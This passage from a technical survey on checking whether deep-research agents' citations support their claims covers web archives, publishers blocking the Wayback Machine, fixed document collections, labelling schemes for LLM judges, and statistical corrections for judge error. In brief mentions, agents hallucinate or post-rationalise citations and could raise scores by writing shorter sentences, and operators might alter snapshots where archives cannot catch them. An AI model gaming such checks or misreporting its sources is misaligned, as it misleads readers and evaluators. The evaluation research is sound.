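2. The TimeGate redirects the program to a copy from around that date.
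3. The copy arrives with its exact capture time and a link to a TimeMap, which lists all the copies the archive holds.

The TimeMap is more useful for a citation check, because the evaluator needs the last copy from before the agent's visit and the first one from after it. Jones and colleagues used such pairs to find pages that had stayed the same, but they required near-identical text. An evaluator only needs to check whether each copy supports the claim, so unrelated changes to the page, such as a new menu, don't matter.

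| Copy from before the visit | Copy from after the visit | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Supports the claim | The page very probably supported it during the visit |
| Supports the claim | Doesn't support it | The page changed, perhaps before the visit and perhaps after |
| Doesn't support it | Supports the claim | The same uncertainty, in the other direction |
| Doesn't support it | Doesn't support it | The page probably didn't support it during the visit |

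Suppose the agent read the transport authority's page on 10 March, and an archive has copies from 1 March and 31 March. The first gives the 12% rise in bus ridership for half a year, and the second gives a full-year figure. If the page changed once, and any moment in the 30 days is equally likely, then

chance that the agent saw the earlier text = days from the visit to the later copy ÷ days between the copies

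This gives 21 ÷ 30 = 70%. Choosing the nearest copy therefore picks the more likely text, but would be wrong in three out of ten such cases. Recording "undecided" is more honest unless one copy was saved very close to the time of the visit.

Two matching copies can mislead if the page changed and then changed back between captures, as a shop's price does during a weekend sale. Archive crawlers also save block pages and pages whose content didn't load, and two empty copies would seem to show that the page didn't support the claim. An archived page may also combine files captured on different dates. If the ridership figure is in a separate data file, the relevant capture date is that file's.

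How often an archived copy of a dead page exists depends heavily on the kind of page. The Internet Archive reports that the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's sample of the ordinary web. In a 2007 study cited by Macgregor and Davidson, Dimitrova and Bugeja could retrieve about 53% of a set of decayed scholarly citations. In Rao and colleagues' data, the Internet Archive had copies of about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent (6.6 ÷ 10.1), so agents seem to cite pages that archives save more often than most.

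### News publishers and the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive's coverage of news is shrinking. In January 2026, Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 banned at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. These sites were in nine countries, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reports that by May the count had reached 382 sites, including 342 local outlets, in ten countries. Some of the increase may reflect a wider search, because Nieman Lab had checked more files by hand and added a crawler, Heritrix, to its list.

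The counts measure attempts to block the Archive, and some may have no effect. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Nieman Lab that the service doesn't use several of the crawler names that publishers ban. One of them is "ia_archiverbot", but The Next Web calls it the Archive's main crawler and reports that 23 major publications block it.

Other measures are harder to get around. The New York Times began what Graham calls a "hard block" in late 2025, and the local newspaper group Advance Local has confirmed one dating from August 2025. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Wayback Machine now shows a message that the *Des Moines Register*'s address "has been excluded". An exclusion prevents new copies and also hides older ones from the public.

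Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive without paying. The Times says they already do, in breach of copyright. The Guardian worries mostly about the Archive's API, which would give a company structured data in bulk. It considers the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. This is a problem for evaluators because automated citation checks depend on the same kind of access.

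The *Baltimore Banner* blocks the Archive because it wants chatbots to link to its own site rather than to a copy. It admits the crawlers used by ChatGPT and Claude, so an agent may be able to read a *Banner* article that the Archive can't save.

Graham calls the Archive "collateral damage" and says it limits bulk downloads and watches for scraping. A 2023 *Washington Post* analysis, which The Next Web cites, found data from the Archive in major AI training sets, so the Internet Archive goes too far when it calls the publishers' concerns unfounded on its help page. However, no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that publishers should settle the dispute over training in court and leave nonprofit archives alone.

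A block on archiving harms citation checks most when an article changes. The current version is usually still on the newspaper's site, but the evaluator can't see last month's version. If the block began after the agent's visit, the archive may have a copy from before the block but none from after. If the site has excluded all its pages from the archive, a deleted article leaves no trace there, and the archive lookup for fabricated addresses will count it as invented.

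Archive blocks also affect sources that were already hard to check. Forums had the highest failure rate when Seo and colleagues fetched cited pages again. Lozo (2026) notes in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* that Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025. An evaluator who turns to the archive after a failed download will often find that the site has blocked the archive too.

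Paid databases such as ProQuest can fill some of the gap, and Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) predicts that researchers will rely on them more. But these databases may hold only one version of an article, not a series of dated copies that would show an edit.

Publishers may eventually have records of their own. SPUR, a coalition that includes the Times and the Guardian, has published a standard for AI companies to report which articles their agents retrieve, load into a model and cite, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. These reports could help confirm that an agent received an article, although the AI companies would write them.

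### DeepResearchGym

A fixed collection removes the need to reconstruct what a page said. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers two such collections, and an agent's developer can connect either in place of a commercial search engine. The first is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million frequently visited pages from 2022. The second is a part of FineWeb with more than 180 million documents from a crawl in December 2024.

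The agent sends its queries to a search service that ranks the documents in the collection, and the agent cites documents by their original web addresses, as it would on the live web. To check a citation, the evaluator sends the address to a second service, which returns the text from the original crawl in about a tenth of a second, even if the live page has since changed or disappeared.

Ning and colleagues tested seven systems on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs. A language model extracted the claims from each report and scored each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The table gives the average score and the share of claims with any citation. It leaves out three systems that produced almost no citations.

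| System | Support score, live search | Support score, ClueWeb22 | Claims with a citation, live search | Claims with a citation, ClueWeb22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 89.1 | 85.4 | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 85.9 | 81.3 | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity's deep research | 55.7 | – | 99.2% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 search preview | 57.7 | – | 56.1% | – |

The two open-source systems scored about four points lower with the fixed collection. Stable text might be expected to raise scores, since no cited page can go missing, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the agents also found different pages and wrote different claims. On individual questions, citation scores with one search system did not reliably predict scores with the other.

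The dashes mark scores that are missing because Perplexity and OpenAI don't let outsiders replace the search engine inside their products. Their systems have only live scores, which are low partly because the products cited some pages that Ning and colleagues could not fully download. A fixed collection would solve this problem, but it can be used only with the open systems.

### BrowseComp-Plus

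For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a much smaller collection around very hard questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers but no list of pages that prove them. The researchers gave the questions and answers to OpenAI's o3 model and had it search for evidence. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every step to the answer.

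The final collection has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. Each question averages about six evidence documents and about 76 distractors, which came up in searches on parts of the question. The selection favours pages that are easy to download, because the team dropped 137 questions when it couldn't scrape one or more of their pages. Some of the failed addresses were hallucinated by o3, but others belonged to the kind of site that also causes problems in real citation checks.

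The benchmark also scores citations by comparing the documents an agent cites with those labelled as evidence. Precision is the share of cited documents that are labelled as evidence, and recall is the share of labelled documents that the agent cites. The table shows how both changed when the team replaced BM25, a keyword search engine, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares the meaning of texts.

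| Model | Precision, keyword search | Precision, meaning-based search | Recall, keyword search | Recall, meaning-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | 91.8% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 83.4% | 51.3% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 64.9% | 31.4% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.1% | 58.9% | 22.3% | 42.6% |

These models date from 2025, but the search engine should still affect results with newer ones. Claude Opus 4's precision rose 24 points with a different search engine and no change to the model. When an evaluator compares two finished products on the live web, a gap of that size might come entirely from their search engines.

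The benchmark's precision score measures whether the documents an agent cites are on its list, not whether they support individual claims. An agent therefore gets credit for a listed document even if it attaches the link to the wrong sentence, and loses credit for an unlisted document that does support its claim. An evaluator could add a claim-by-claim check, since the text of every document is available.

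### What a fixed collection gains and loses

The main benefit of a fixed document collection is that scores can be repeated. If an agent's citations improve after an update, the developer knows that changes to the web didn't cause the improvement. Every agent and judge uses the same version of each document, though an agent may see less of it than the judge does. In the main BrowseComp-Plus tests, agents received only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each search result.

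Testing agents on the live web can also understate their ability. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with live web access and with saved, hand-checked copies of the tasks' reference pages. With the saved pages, the share of tasks completed on a web-search test rose from 24.5% to 59.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 71.0% to 78.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other models also did better with them on a research test, one by 38 points.

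Problems recorded in the agents' logs may explain some of the gain from using the saved collection. Reference pages had disappeared after site updates, some sites sent empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and advertising took up space in the model's input. Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gain to avoiding an unstable web, because the saved collection also changed what the agents could find. They measured completed tasks, not citations, but an agent that receives garbled text will have trouble citing it correctly.

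Searching a small collection is easier than searching the web. To test this, Chen, Ma and colleagues made their collection almost 100 times larger by adding millions of FineWeb pages. The accuracy of the small model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with meaning-based search but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They did not repeat the test with the strongest models.

Fixed collections don't cover current events, so neither of DeepResearchGym's collections could support a claim about bus ridership in 2025. A model has also probably seen many of the old pages in training, so at the same high score, more of its citations may be post-rationalised on a fixed collection than on recent news.

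### Choosing between a snapshot, an archive and a collection

The three kinds of saved text fail in different places.

| | Agent's snapshot | Outside archive | Fixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every page the agent fetched, including private and licensed ones | Public pages that the archive happened to save, with gaps for news and forums | Every document the agent can cite, but nothing newer or outside the collection |
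| Independence | Weak if the operator keeps the only copy | Strong evidence of what the site sent the archive, though not of what the agent received | Strong, because the operator can't change the text |
| Realism | A normal run on the live web | A normal run on the live web | A smaller, older web with a different search engine |

A developer comparing two versions of an agent should use a fixed collection, and add a smaller live test to catch problems with real websites. Someone checking a commercial product has to work with the live web. They should use the agent's snapshot if the operator will share it, and a public web archive otherwise.

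An evaluator can also use the Archive to check whether the operator altered its snapshots. The evaluator picks cited pages whose archived copies from before and after the visit agree on the cited fact, then compares those copies with the operator's snapshots. If all 50 pages in a random sample match, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the operator altered the cited fact in fewer than about 6% of such pages (3 ÷ 50). The test can't cover articles from publishers that block the Archive, and an operator who wanted to avoid being caught would alter one of those.

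## Judging whether the page supports the claim

Once the evaluator has the right text, from a snapshot, an archive or the live page, the judge finds the part relevant to the claim, compares the two and chooses a label, and each of these steps can change the verdict.

### Finding the passage

Suppose a report says "94% of the city's scheduled buses ran on time in 2025" and cites the transport authority's annual report. Page 3 gives punctuality as 94%, but a note on page 31 explains that this figure leaves out cancelled buses. A scheduled bus that never ran wasn't on time, so the annual report doesn't support the claim.

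In ReportBench, Li and colleagues have GPT-4o find the passage that is most relevant to the statement and supports it, then compare the two. The comparison is short, and they keep the passage so a person can inspect it later. But the model would almost certainly pick the sentence on page 3, and the judge would accept the claim without seeing the note. Asking for a supporting passage makes this more likely, because a passage that limits the claim doesn't fit the request.

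Du and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the whole page. That text would include the note, but the judge would have to find it among 40 pages and connect it with a number near the beginning. In a long text, the judge might also base its verdict on a similar sentence about something else, such as tram punctuality. A one-word verdict doesn't show which sentence the judge used.

Chen and colleagues save money by having a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, shorten each page to about a fifth of its length. The larger GPT-4.1-mini then judges the claim from the summary. The small model also receives the claims, with instructions to keep anything that could support, contradict or explain them, in the page's own words where possible. These instructions are sensible, but the weaker model now selects the evidence for the judge. If it omits the note on page 31, the judge can't detect the omission.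 Seeing the claim may also lead the small model to copy its wording and write that 94% of scheduled buses ran on time.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, describe a checking agent that partly solves this problem. It summarises each document, then asks the document follow-up questions about details the summary may have left out. "Which buses does the 94% cover?" would probably lead to the note. They also tested four older checkers that match claims against short search-engine snippets, and these accepted only 37% to 58% of the claims that were supported. Huang and colleagues put this down to evidence that is spread across a document instead of sitting in one sentence. (The checkers searched the web for their own evidence, so some of the misses may have been failed searches.)

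If a page is short, it is safest to give the judge all of it. For a long document, the evaluator can search once for passages that support the claim and again for passages that limit or contradict it, then give the judge both sets with their headings. A program can confirm that each passage appears on the page, as Hirsch and colleagues do with logged text.

### Choosing the labels

Du and colleagues' FACT method uses two labels, "support" and "not support". These are easy to count, but "not support" covers both pages that contradict the claim and pages that never mention its subject.

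Chen and colleagues use the labels "supported", "insufficient" and "contradictory". Their judge may choose "supported" only if the support is clear. "Insufficient" covers weak support, unrelated pages and text that only says "page not found". Their citation score counts only the supported claims, so a contradiction lowers an agent's score no more than a missing page does. The labels are still worth recording separately, because someone correcting the report would rewrite a contradicted claim, look for a better source for an unsupported one, and try the download again if the page was missing.

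Labels with definitions make the judge decide something more specific than a rating from 0 to 10 does. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tried such ratings for several qualities of a report, including how it attaches its citations, and the ratings agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Judges that had formed a good overall impression rarely looked for errors.

### Existence, fidelity and applicability

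Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, give each citation three separate marks. They test reports on Chinese law, where a citation usually names a statute or a court case:

- **Existence** asks whether the source can be found. A law that exists but has expired or isn't yet in force gets half a mark.
- **Fidelity** asks whether the report describes the source accurately. A minor omission costs nothing, while leaving out something important costs half the mark.
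- **Applicability** asks whether the source supports the claim that the report uses it for. Partial support gets half a mark, and so does a conclusion that goes further than the source allows.

Each mark lies between 0 and 1, and the citation's score is their product:

score = existence × fidelity × applicability

A source that nobody can find therefore scores 0, whatever claim the report cites it for. Multiplying the scores can also count one mistake twice. If a report drops an important condition from a rule and then applies the rule too widely, it may get 0.5 for fidelity and 0.5 for applicability, for a total score of 0.25.

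The table compares the three schemes. Its LegalCiteTrust entries are for a source that exists, is in force and is described accurately wherever the judge can tell.

| What the judge finds | FACT's two labels | Chen and colleagues' three labels | LegalCiteTrust's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page states the claim | Support | Supported | 1 |
| The page supports only a weaker claim | The judge has to choose | Insufficient | 0.5 |
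| The page is on the topic but doesn't address the claim | Not support | Insufficient | 0 |
| The page says the opposite | Not support | Contradictory | 0 |
| The judge has too little of the source's text | Not support | Insufficient | 1 |

The schemes differ most in the last row. Two of them count missing text against the agent, while LegalCiteTrust gives full marks for anything the judge couldn't assess, which affects its averages. For example, GPT-5 cited only one court case, and it got full marks for fidelity and applicability even though the checking program couldn't find it.

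The same rule probably explains why scores fell when a model revised its reports after learning which citations didn't exist. The average fidelity of the remaining court cases fell from 0.81 to 0.78, and their applicability from 0.83 to 0.76. Removing citations that automatically get full marks would lower both averages even if the other scores stayed the same. The paper concludes that removing nonexistent sources doesn't improve the use of real ones, which may also be true.

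Separate marks help repair a report. Feedback on existence alone raised the average score per report from 0.74 to 0.81, and feedback on all three marks raised it to 0.89. Some of that gain may come from fitting the reports to the judge, since the same procedure supplied both the feedback and the final score.

Outside law, fidelity and applicability are often the same, because a sentence like "ridership rose 12%" both describes the page and makes the claim. The distinction matters more when a report describes a source and then draws a conclusion from it.

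### Relevance and support

A page can be about the right subject and still not support the claim. If a report claims that electric buses cost less to run than diesel ones, and cites a page that lists the battery sizes of a city's electric buses, the page is relevant but contains no information about costs.

A real mismatch from LegalCiteTrust is harder to spot. A report by Qwen's deep-research agent said that the ordinary right to revoke a gift doesn't apply when a divorce agreement gives away a house. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which does deal with revoking gifts. But the article lets donors revoke a gift before the property changes hands, with a few exceptions. Divorce agreements aren't among them, so the article on its own suggests that the ordinary right does apply.

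Judges that accept relevance as support make the opposite error from the snippet checkers. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-Researcher, an open-source deep-research agent, as a fact-checker, it accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. Requiring the judge to quote the words that support the claim before it gives a verdict can reduce this error, because a page that is only relevant, like the battery page, contains no such words.

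Filtering pages by relevance before checking support also works poorly, because a page on another topic can still support the claim. A city's budget may not look relevant to electric buses, but one line in it could give the cost of running them.

### Six hard cases

Two judges who find the same passage may still disagree about how closely a claim has to follow it. Under a strict rule, a claim passes only if a cited page states it with the same limits. Under a lenient rule, it passes if an ordinary reader would call it a fair use of the cited pages. The claim in each of these invented examples fails the strict rule but passes the lenient one.

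| Problem | What the source contains | What the report says |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | "The new buses use 20% less fuel on hilly routes." | The new buses use 20% less fuel. |
| Changed time period | "In 2023, 41% of residents took a bus every week." | 41% of residents take a bus every week. (Written in 2026) |
| Calculated number | 40 million trips in 2024 and 46 million in 2025 | Trips rose 15% in 2025. |
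| Conclusion from two pages | One page says that the N4 night bus runs only at weekends. Another says that the festival is on a Tuesday. | The N4 won't run on the night of the festival. |
| Quoted source | A newspaper writes: "A union survey found that 60% of drivers plan to quit." | 60% of drivers plan to quit. |
| Fact in a chart | A bar chart of delays, with the tallest bar in November | Delays were longest in November. |

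**Dropped qualifier.** A flat city that bought the buses because of this sentence might save much less fuel than it expected, which is a good reason to be strict. But every summary leaves something out, so a judge who objects to every omission will reject most summaries. Few readers would mind if "about 20%" became "20%". LegalCiteTrust reasonably distinguishes minor omissions from important ones, but the evaluator has to define the difference. One test is whether the missing words change where, when or to whom the claim applies, as they do in the fuel claim.

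**Changed time period.** People often use the present tense for the latest available figure, and most journalists would do so here if the city surveys its residents every five years. The strict objection is that a reader in 2026 can't tell that the figure is three years old, and adding "in 2023" would have fixed that. Neither rule should accept "in 2025, 41% of residents took a bus every week", because the page gives no figure for 2025.

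**Calculated number.** The 15% figure is correct, since 46 ÷ 40 = 1.15, and Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support allows simple arithmetic. A strict evaluator could object that a reader won't find "15%" on the page, and that a language model checking the claim can get the arithmetic wrong. The lenient rule seems better here, provided it covers only the arithmetic. If a page gives 40 million trips and a population of 2 million, the rule would not cover "each resident made 20 trips on average", because that claim also assumes that no visitors took the bus.

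An agent may combine two pages to reach a conclusion that neither states. For example, if a timetable shows that the N4 night bus doesn't run on Tuesdays and another page says a festival falls on a Tuesday, the agent may claim that the N4 won't run on the night of the festival. A rule that rejects every inference rewards agents for copying sentences, but this inference could be wrong, because the authority might put on extra night buses that neither page mentions. It helps to ask what else would have to be true for the claim to hold. "The N4 doesn't normally run on Tuesdays" needs only the timetable, so even a strict judge could accept it. The claim about the festival also needs the timetable to stay the same that night.

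Suppose an agent's report states a figure as fact and cites a newspaper article that attributes the figure to a union survey. A lenient judge accepts the claim because a reader can find the figure on the page. A strict judge objects that the article shows only what the survey found, and that the union may want the number to look high. Adding "according to a union survey" to the claim would satisfy both judges.

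The difference becomes serious when a page quotes someone it disagrees with. Another report by Qwen's agent in LegalCiteTrust cited a real appeal judgment about a family's property and said the court had treated the transfer of some land rights as a gift. One of the parties had argued this, but the court rejected it. Both rules should reject the citation, but a citation judge who sees only a short passage might see the party's argument without the court's answer.

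When the supporting fact is in a chart, a lenient rule accepts the claim because anyone who opens the page can see, for example, which bar is tallest. The case for a stricter rule is that a judge working from extracted text can't see the chart and shouldn't guess. For that judge, "insufficient" is a more accurate label than "not supported", and the evaluator can then show a screenshot to a person or a model that reads images. If the bars have no numbers, a reader may fairly estimate "about nine minutes", but not "9.3 minutes". Tables cause a related problem when the extracted text omits their headings.

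The evaluator also has to decide how much one bad detail should count. Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences, to avoid mistakes in splitting them, and if any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradicted, the whole sentence gets that label. This stops half-true sentences from passing, but it penalises long ones. If each detail has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a sentence with one detail has a 95% chance of passing, and one with four has an 81% chance (0.95⁴). An agent could therefore raise its score just by writing shorter sentences.

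### DeepFact's objection

All these rules compare a claim only with the pages cited for it. Huang and colleagues object that this ignores uncited claims, which often combine several documents. They also argue that it confuses support from one text with support from the scientific literature. The cited source may be outdated or disputed, or the agent may have picked it because it agreed with the claim. Their own agent therefore searches for evidence beyond the report's sources.

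Suppose a report cites a 2015 study that found electric buses cost more than diesel ones over their lifetime, but most later studies have found the reverse. If the report presents the 2015 result as a general fact, a lenient citation check may well pass it. A search of the later studies would reveal the problem.

Checking whether a claim is true can't show whether readers can rely on the link, though the objection is right about what a citation check misses. If a report states a well-known fact and links to the transport authority's lost-property page, Huang and colleagues' method would accept the claim, but a reader who followed the link would find no support for it. An evaluator who checked only facts wouldn't know how often this happened.

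Fact checking is also harder and more expensive. Specialists working alone judged only 60.8% of DeepFact's test claims correctly. With GPT-4.1, the checking agent costs about $1.16 per claim. At that price, checking the 127 statements that Li and colleagues found in an average report by OpenAI's agent would cost about $147. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces this to about $27, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%.

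ReportBench's web check of uncited statements partly addresses the objection. Two Gemini models with web access each judge every uncited statement three times, and the majority verdict decides. But a cited statement can still pass if the source supporting it is outdated. Running the web check on cited statements too would catch some of these cases, as long as the evaluator kept its verdict separate from the verdict on whether the source supports the statement.

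## How far the judges of support can be trusted

Even when the rules for support are clear, a judge can apply them badly, and the share of citations rejected can differ several-fold between judges. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic judges on the same cited answers to research questions. The most lenient judge rejected about 3% of the citations and the strictest up to 18%.

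Four open models wrote the answers, either following the prompts of two literature-review agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or working without an agent. The 3% is for models without an agent. Rates were a few points higher with an agent, so the range slightly overstates how much the choice of judge matters. But when three of the judges checked the same 300 citations, they rejected 4%, 7% and 18% of them.

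### Which citations the judges reject

The three judges mostly agreed on which citations to accept, with agreement between 0.90 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. On which citations to reject, agreement was only 0.27 to 0.30. The measure is

agreement on rejections = 2 × citations both judges rejected ÷ (citations the first rejected + citations the second rejected)

The counts can be calculated from the published shares and agreement figures. AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI are both small models, the first trained to check citations and the second to decide whether one text follows from another.

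| Pair of judges | First rejected | Second rejected | Both rejected | Agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 | 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 | 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column shows what the agreement would be if the stricter judge had rejected everything the other one did. DeBERTa-NLI rejected four times as many citations as AttrScore-3B, so their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39, and the 0.27 mostly reflects how strict each one is. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o are the more worrying pair. They rejected similar numbers of citations, but only five were the same. (With so few rejections the figure is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50.)

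Someone who used GPT-4o's list to correct the reports would check 20 citations, 15 of which AttrScore-3B had accepted. Nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so we can't tell which judge was right.

### Recall and specificity

A judge's recall is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Goo and colleagues measured both on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with passages from papers. People had labelled 137 of the 208 pairs as supported and the other 71 as unsupported.

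Together with the agent's true accuracy, these rates determine the score that the judge produces. Let q be the true share of supported citations, r the judge's recall and t its specificity. The judge correctly accepts a share qr of all citations and wrongly accepts a share (1 − q)(1 − t). It rejects the rest:

measured unsupported share = 1 − [qr + (1 − q)(1 − t)]

Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 citations support their claims. AttrScore-3B has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54, so on average it accepts 81 of the 90 good citations and 4.6 of the 10 bad ones. It rejects the other 14.4, which is not far from the 10 that are actually bad. But 9 of the 14.4 are good citations, so the list of rejections is much less accurate than the total.

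| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Unsupported share expected at q = 0.9 | Share rejected among the 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 14% | 4% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | 54% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 58% | 7% |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 73% | – |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 77% | 18% |

The expected shares run from 14% to 77%, a far wider spread than the judges showed on the agents' citations. No other value of q would make the expected shares match the observed ones. A judge with GPT-4o's SciFact rates would accept only 46% of citations even if all were good, but GPT-4o accepted 93% of the 300. Its recall on the agents' citations must have been about twice as high as on SciFact.

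One likely reason is that agents often stay close to the wording of the passage they cite, which makes support easy to recognise, while people wrote SciFact's claims separately. Whatever the cause, error rates measured on one dataset need not carry over to another. Goo and colleagues argue that most of the strict judges' extra rejections were of good citations, and point to DeBERTa-NLI's recall of 0.25. They may be right, but that recall can't be right for a judge that accepted 82% of the citations.

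### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows a judge's recall and specificity, rearranging the formula gives the true share of supported citations. With p as the share that the judge accepted,

q = (p + t − 1) ÷ (r + t − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With GPT-4o's SciFact rates, the correction would turn the 93% into an estimate that 224% of the citations were supported. The evaluator can at least tell from an impossible estimate that the rates don't apply, but a smaller mismatch can produce a believable one. If r is really 0.95 but the evaluator uses 0.90, with t = 0.8, an agent with 90% accuracy gets an estimate of 96%.

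*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only when the labelled examples resemble the material under test and there are enough of them to estimate both rates. For a citation check, that means having people label a random sample of the agent's own citations.

Suppose 200 labeled pairs include 180 supported ones, of which the judge accepts 162, and 20 unsupported ones, of which it rejects 16. The judge's acceptance rate for supported pairs is then r = 0.9, and its rejection rate for unsupported pairs is t = 0.8. If it accepts 830 of 1,000 new pairs, the corrected estimate of the share that are supported is (0.83 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 90%. The 95% interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in all three rates, is about seven points either way.

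But the 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 90%, plus or minus about four points. For a single agent, the corrected score is less precise than that estimate. The correction becomes useful when an evaluator reuses one set of labels for many agents or many months of reports, but that is also when the judge's error rates are most likely to have changed.

The interval also widens quickly for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with 1 ÷ (r + t − 1)². If r + t = 1, the judge accepts good and bad citations at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy. On SciFact, r + t is only 1.22 for DeBERTa-NLI. Measuring recall well matters more for an accurate agent, because when 90% of citations are supported, an error in r shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in t.

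A very lenient judge causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluates agents handling customers' transactions, and found that it caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and flagged nothing in one test. We can learn almost nothing about the true defect rate from a near-zero result by such a judge, and the same would hold for a citation judge that rarely rejects anything.

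When an evaluator compares two agents, the judge may also make more mistakes on one than on the other. If one agent copies its sources' wording and the other paraphrases, the judge will probably have higher recall on the first agent's citations and give it a better score even if both agents are equally accurate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* corrects each group separately for this reason. In two out of three of its comparisons between pairs of groups, an error of five points in each group's rate would have left it unclear which group had the higher rate.

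### A limit on missed citations

A corrected average doesn't tell anyone which citations to check by hand. For that, Goo and colleagues propose a cutoff on the judge's score, chosen so that only a known share of bad citations should slip past it. With 99 examples and a tolerance of 10%, the method works like this:

1. People label citations until they have found n = 99 that are unsupported.
2. The judge gives each of the 99 a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the page supports the claim.
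3. The evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
4. The evaluator computes k = (n + 1) × (1 − tolerance) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, rounding up if the result isn't a whole number.
5. The 90th score becomes the cutoff. The evaluator flags every new citation that scores at or below it, and a person checks those.

This works because a new unsupported citation, if it is the same kind as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ordered by score. In 90 of those places its score is at or below the cutoff, so the evaluator has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This is true even if the judge's scores are poor, but a poor judge also gives good citations low scores, so people have more to check.

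Adding 1 to n matters mainly for small samples. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, the cutoff caught 85% of unsupported citations without the adjustment and 92% with it.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 99 that people might have labelled. For any particular set, the true catch rate would usually be between 83% and 95%. The method also does not limit how many good citations it flags.

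The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new unsupported citations are like the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues show how badly the method can fail when this assumption doesn't hold. They first set the cutoff using QASA, a collection of questions about research papers, with unrelated passages from the same paper as the unsupported examples. These were easy to reject. The judge, AttrScore-3B, gave them an average score of 0.20, and a cutoff of 0.42 caught 90% of them. But in SciFact's unsupported pairs, the passage is about the right subject and contradicts the claim. The judge gave these an average score of 0.50, and the same cutoff caught 37%.

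Raising the cutoff to 0.83 brought the catch rate on SciFact back to 90%, but it would also flag about 46% of the agents' citations. The original cutoff flagged only 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2. With so many flagged, the evaluator might as well have people check every citation. The agents' real errors probably fall between the two datasets in difficulty, so neither cutoff is right for them.

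Goo and colleagues recommend setting a new cutoff for each system, using at least 200 of its flagged citations. Taken literally, this would make the cutoff too low, because flagged citations all have low scores and the sample would leave out the unsupported citations that the judge had accepted. The evaluator needs a random sample instead, which requires a lot of human labeling. If 10% of an agent's citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 990 citations to find 99 unsupported ones.

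*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a different guarantee, a limit on the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the evaluator counts the judge's mistakes on labelled examples above it and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. For example, 29 verdicts with no mistakes put the error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. When the judge isn't confident enough, it searches the web and tries again, and if it still isn't, it leaves the case undecided.

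Badshah and colleagues tested this on short factual questions. A citation judge has to work from the cited page alone, but it could leave hard cases to a person. However, when most citations are good, a judge can have a low error rate among its verdicts and still miss the bad ones. If 95% of an agent's citations support their claims, a judge that accepts every citation is wrong only 5% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

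### Comparisons with people

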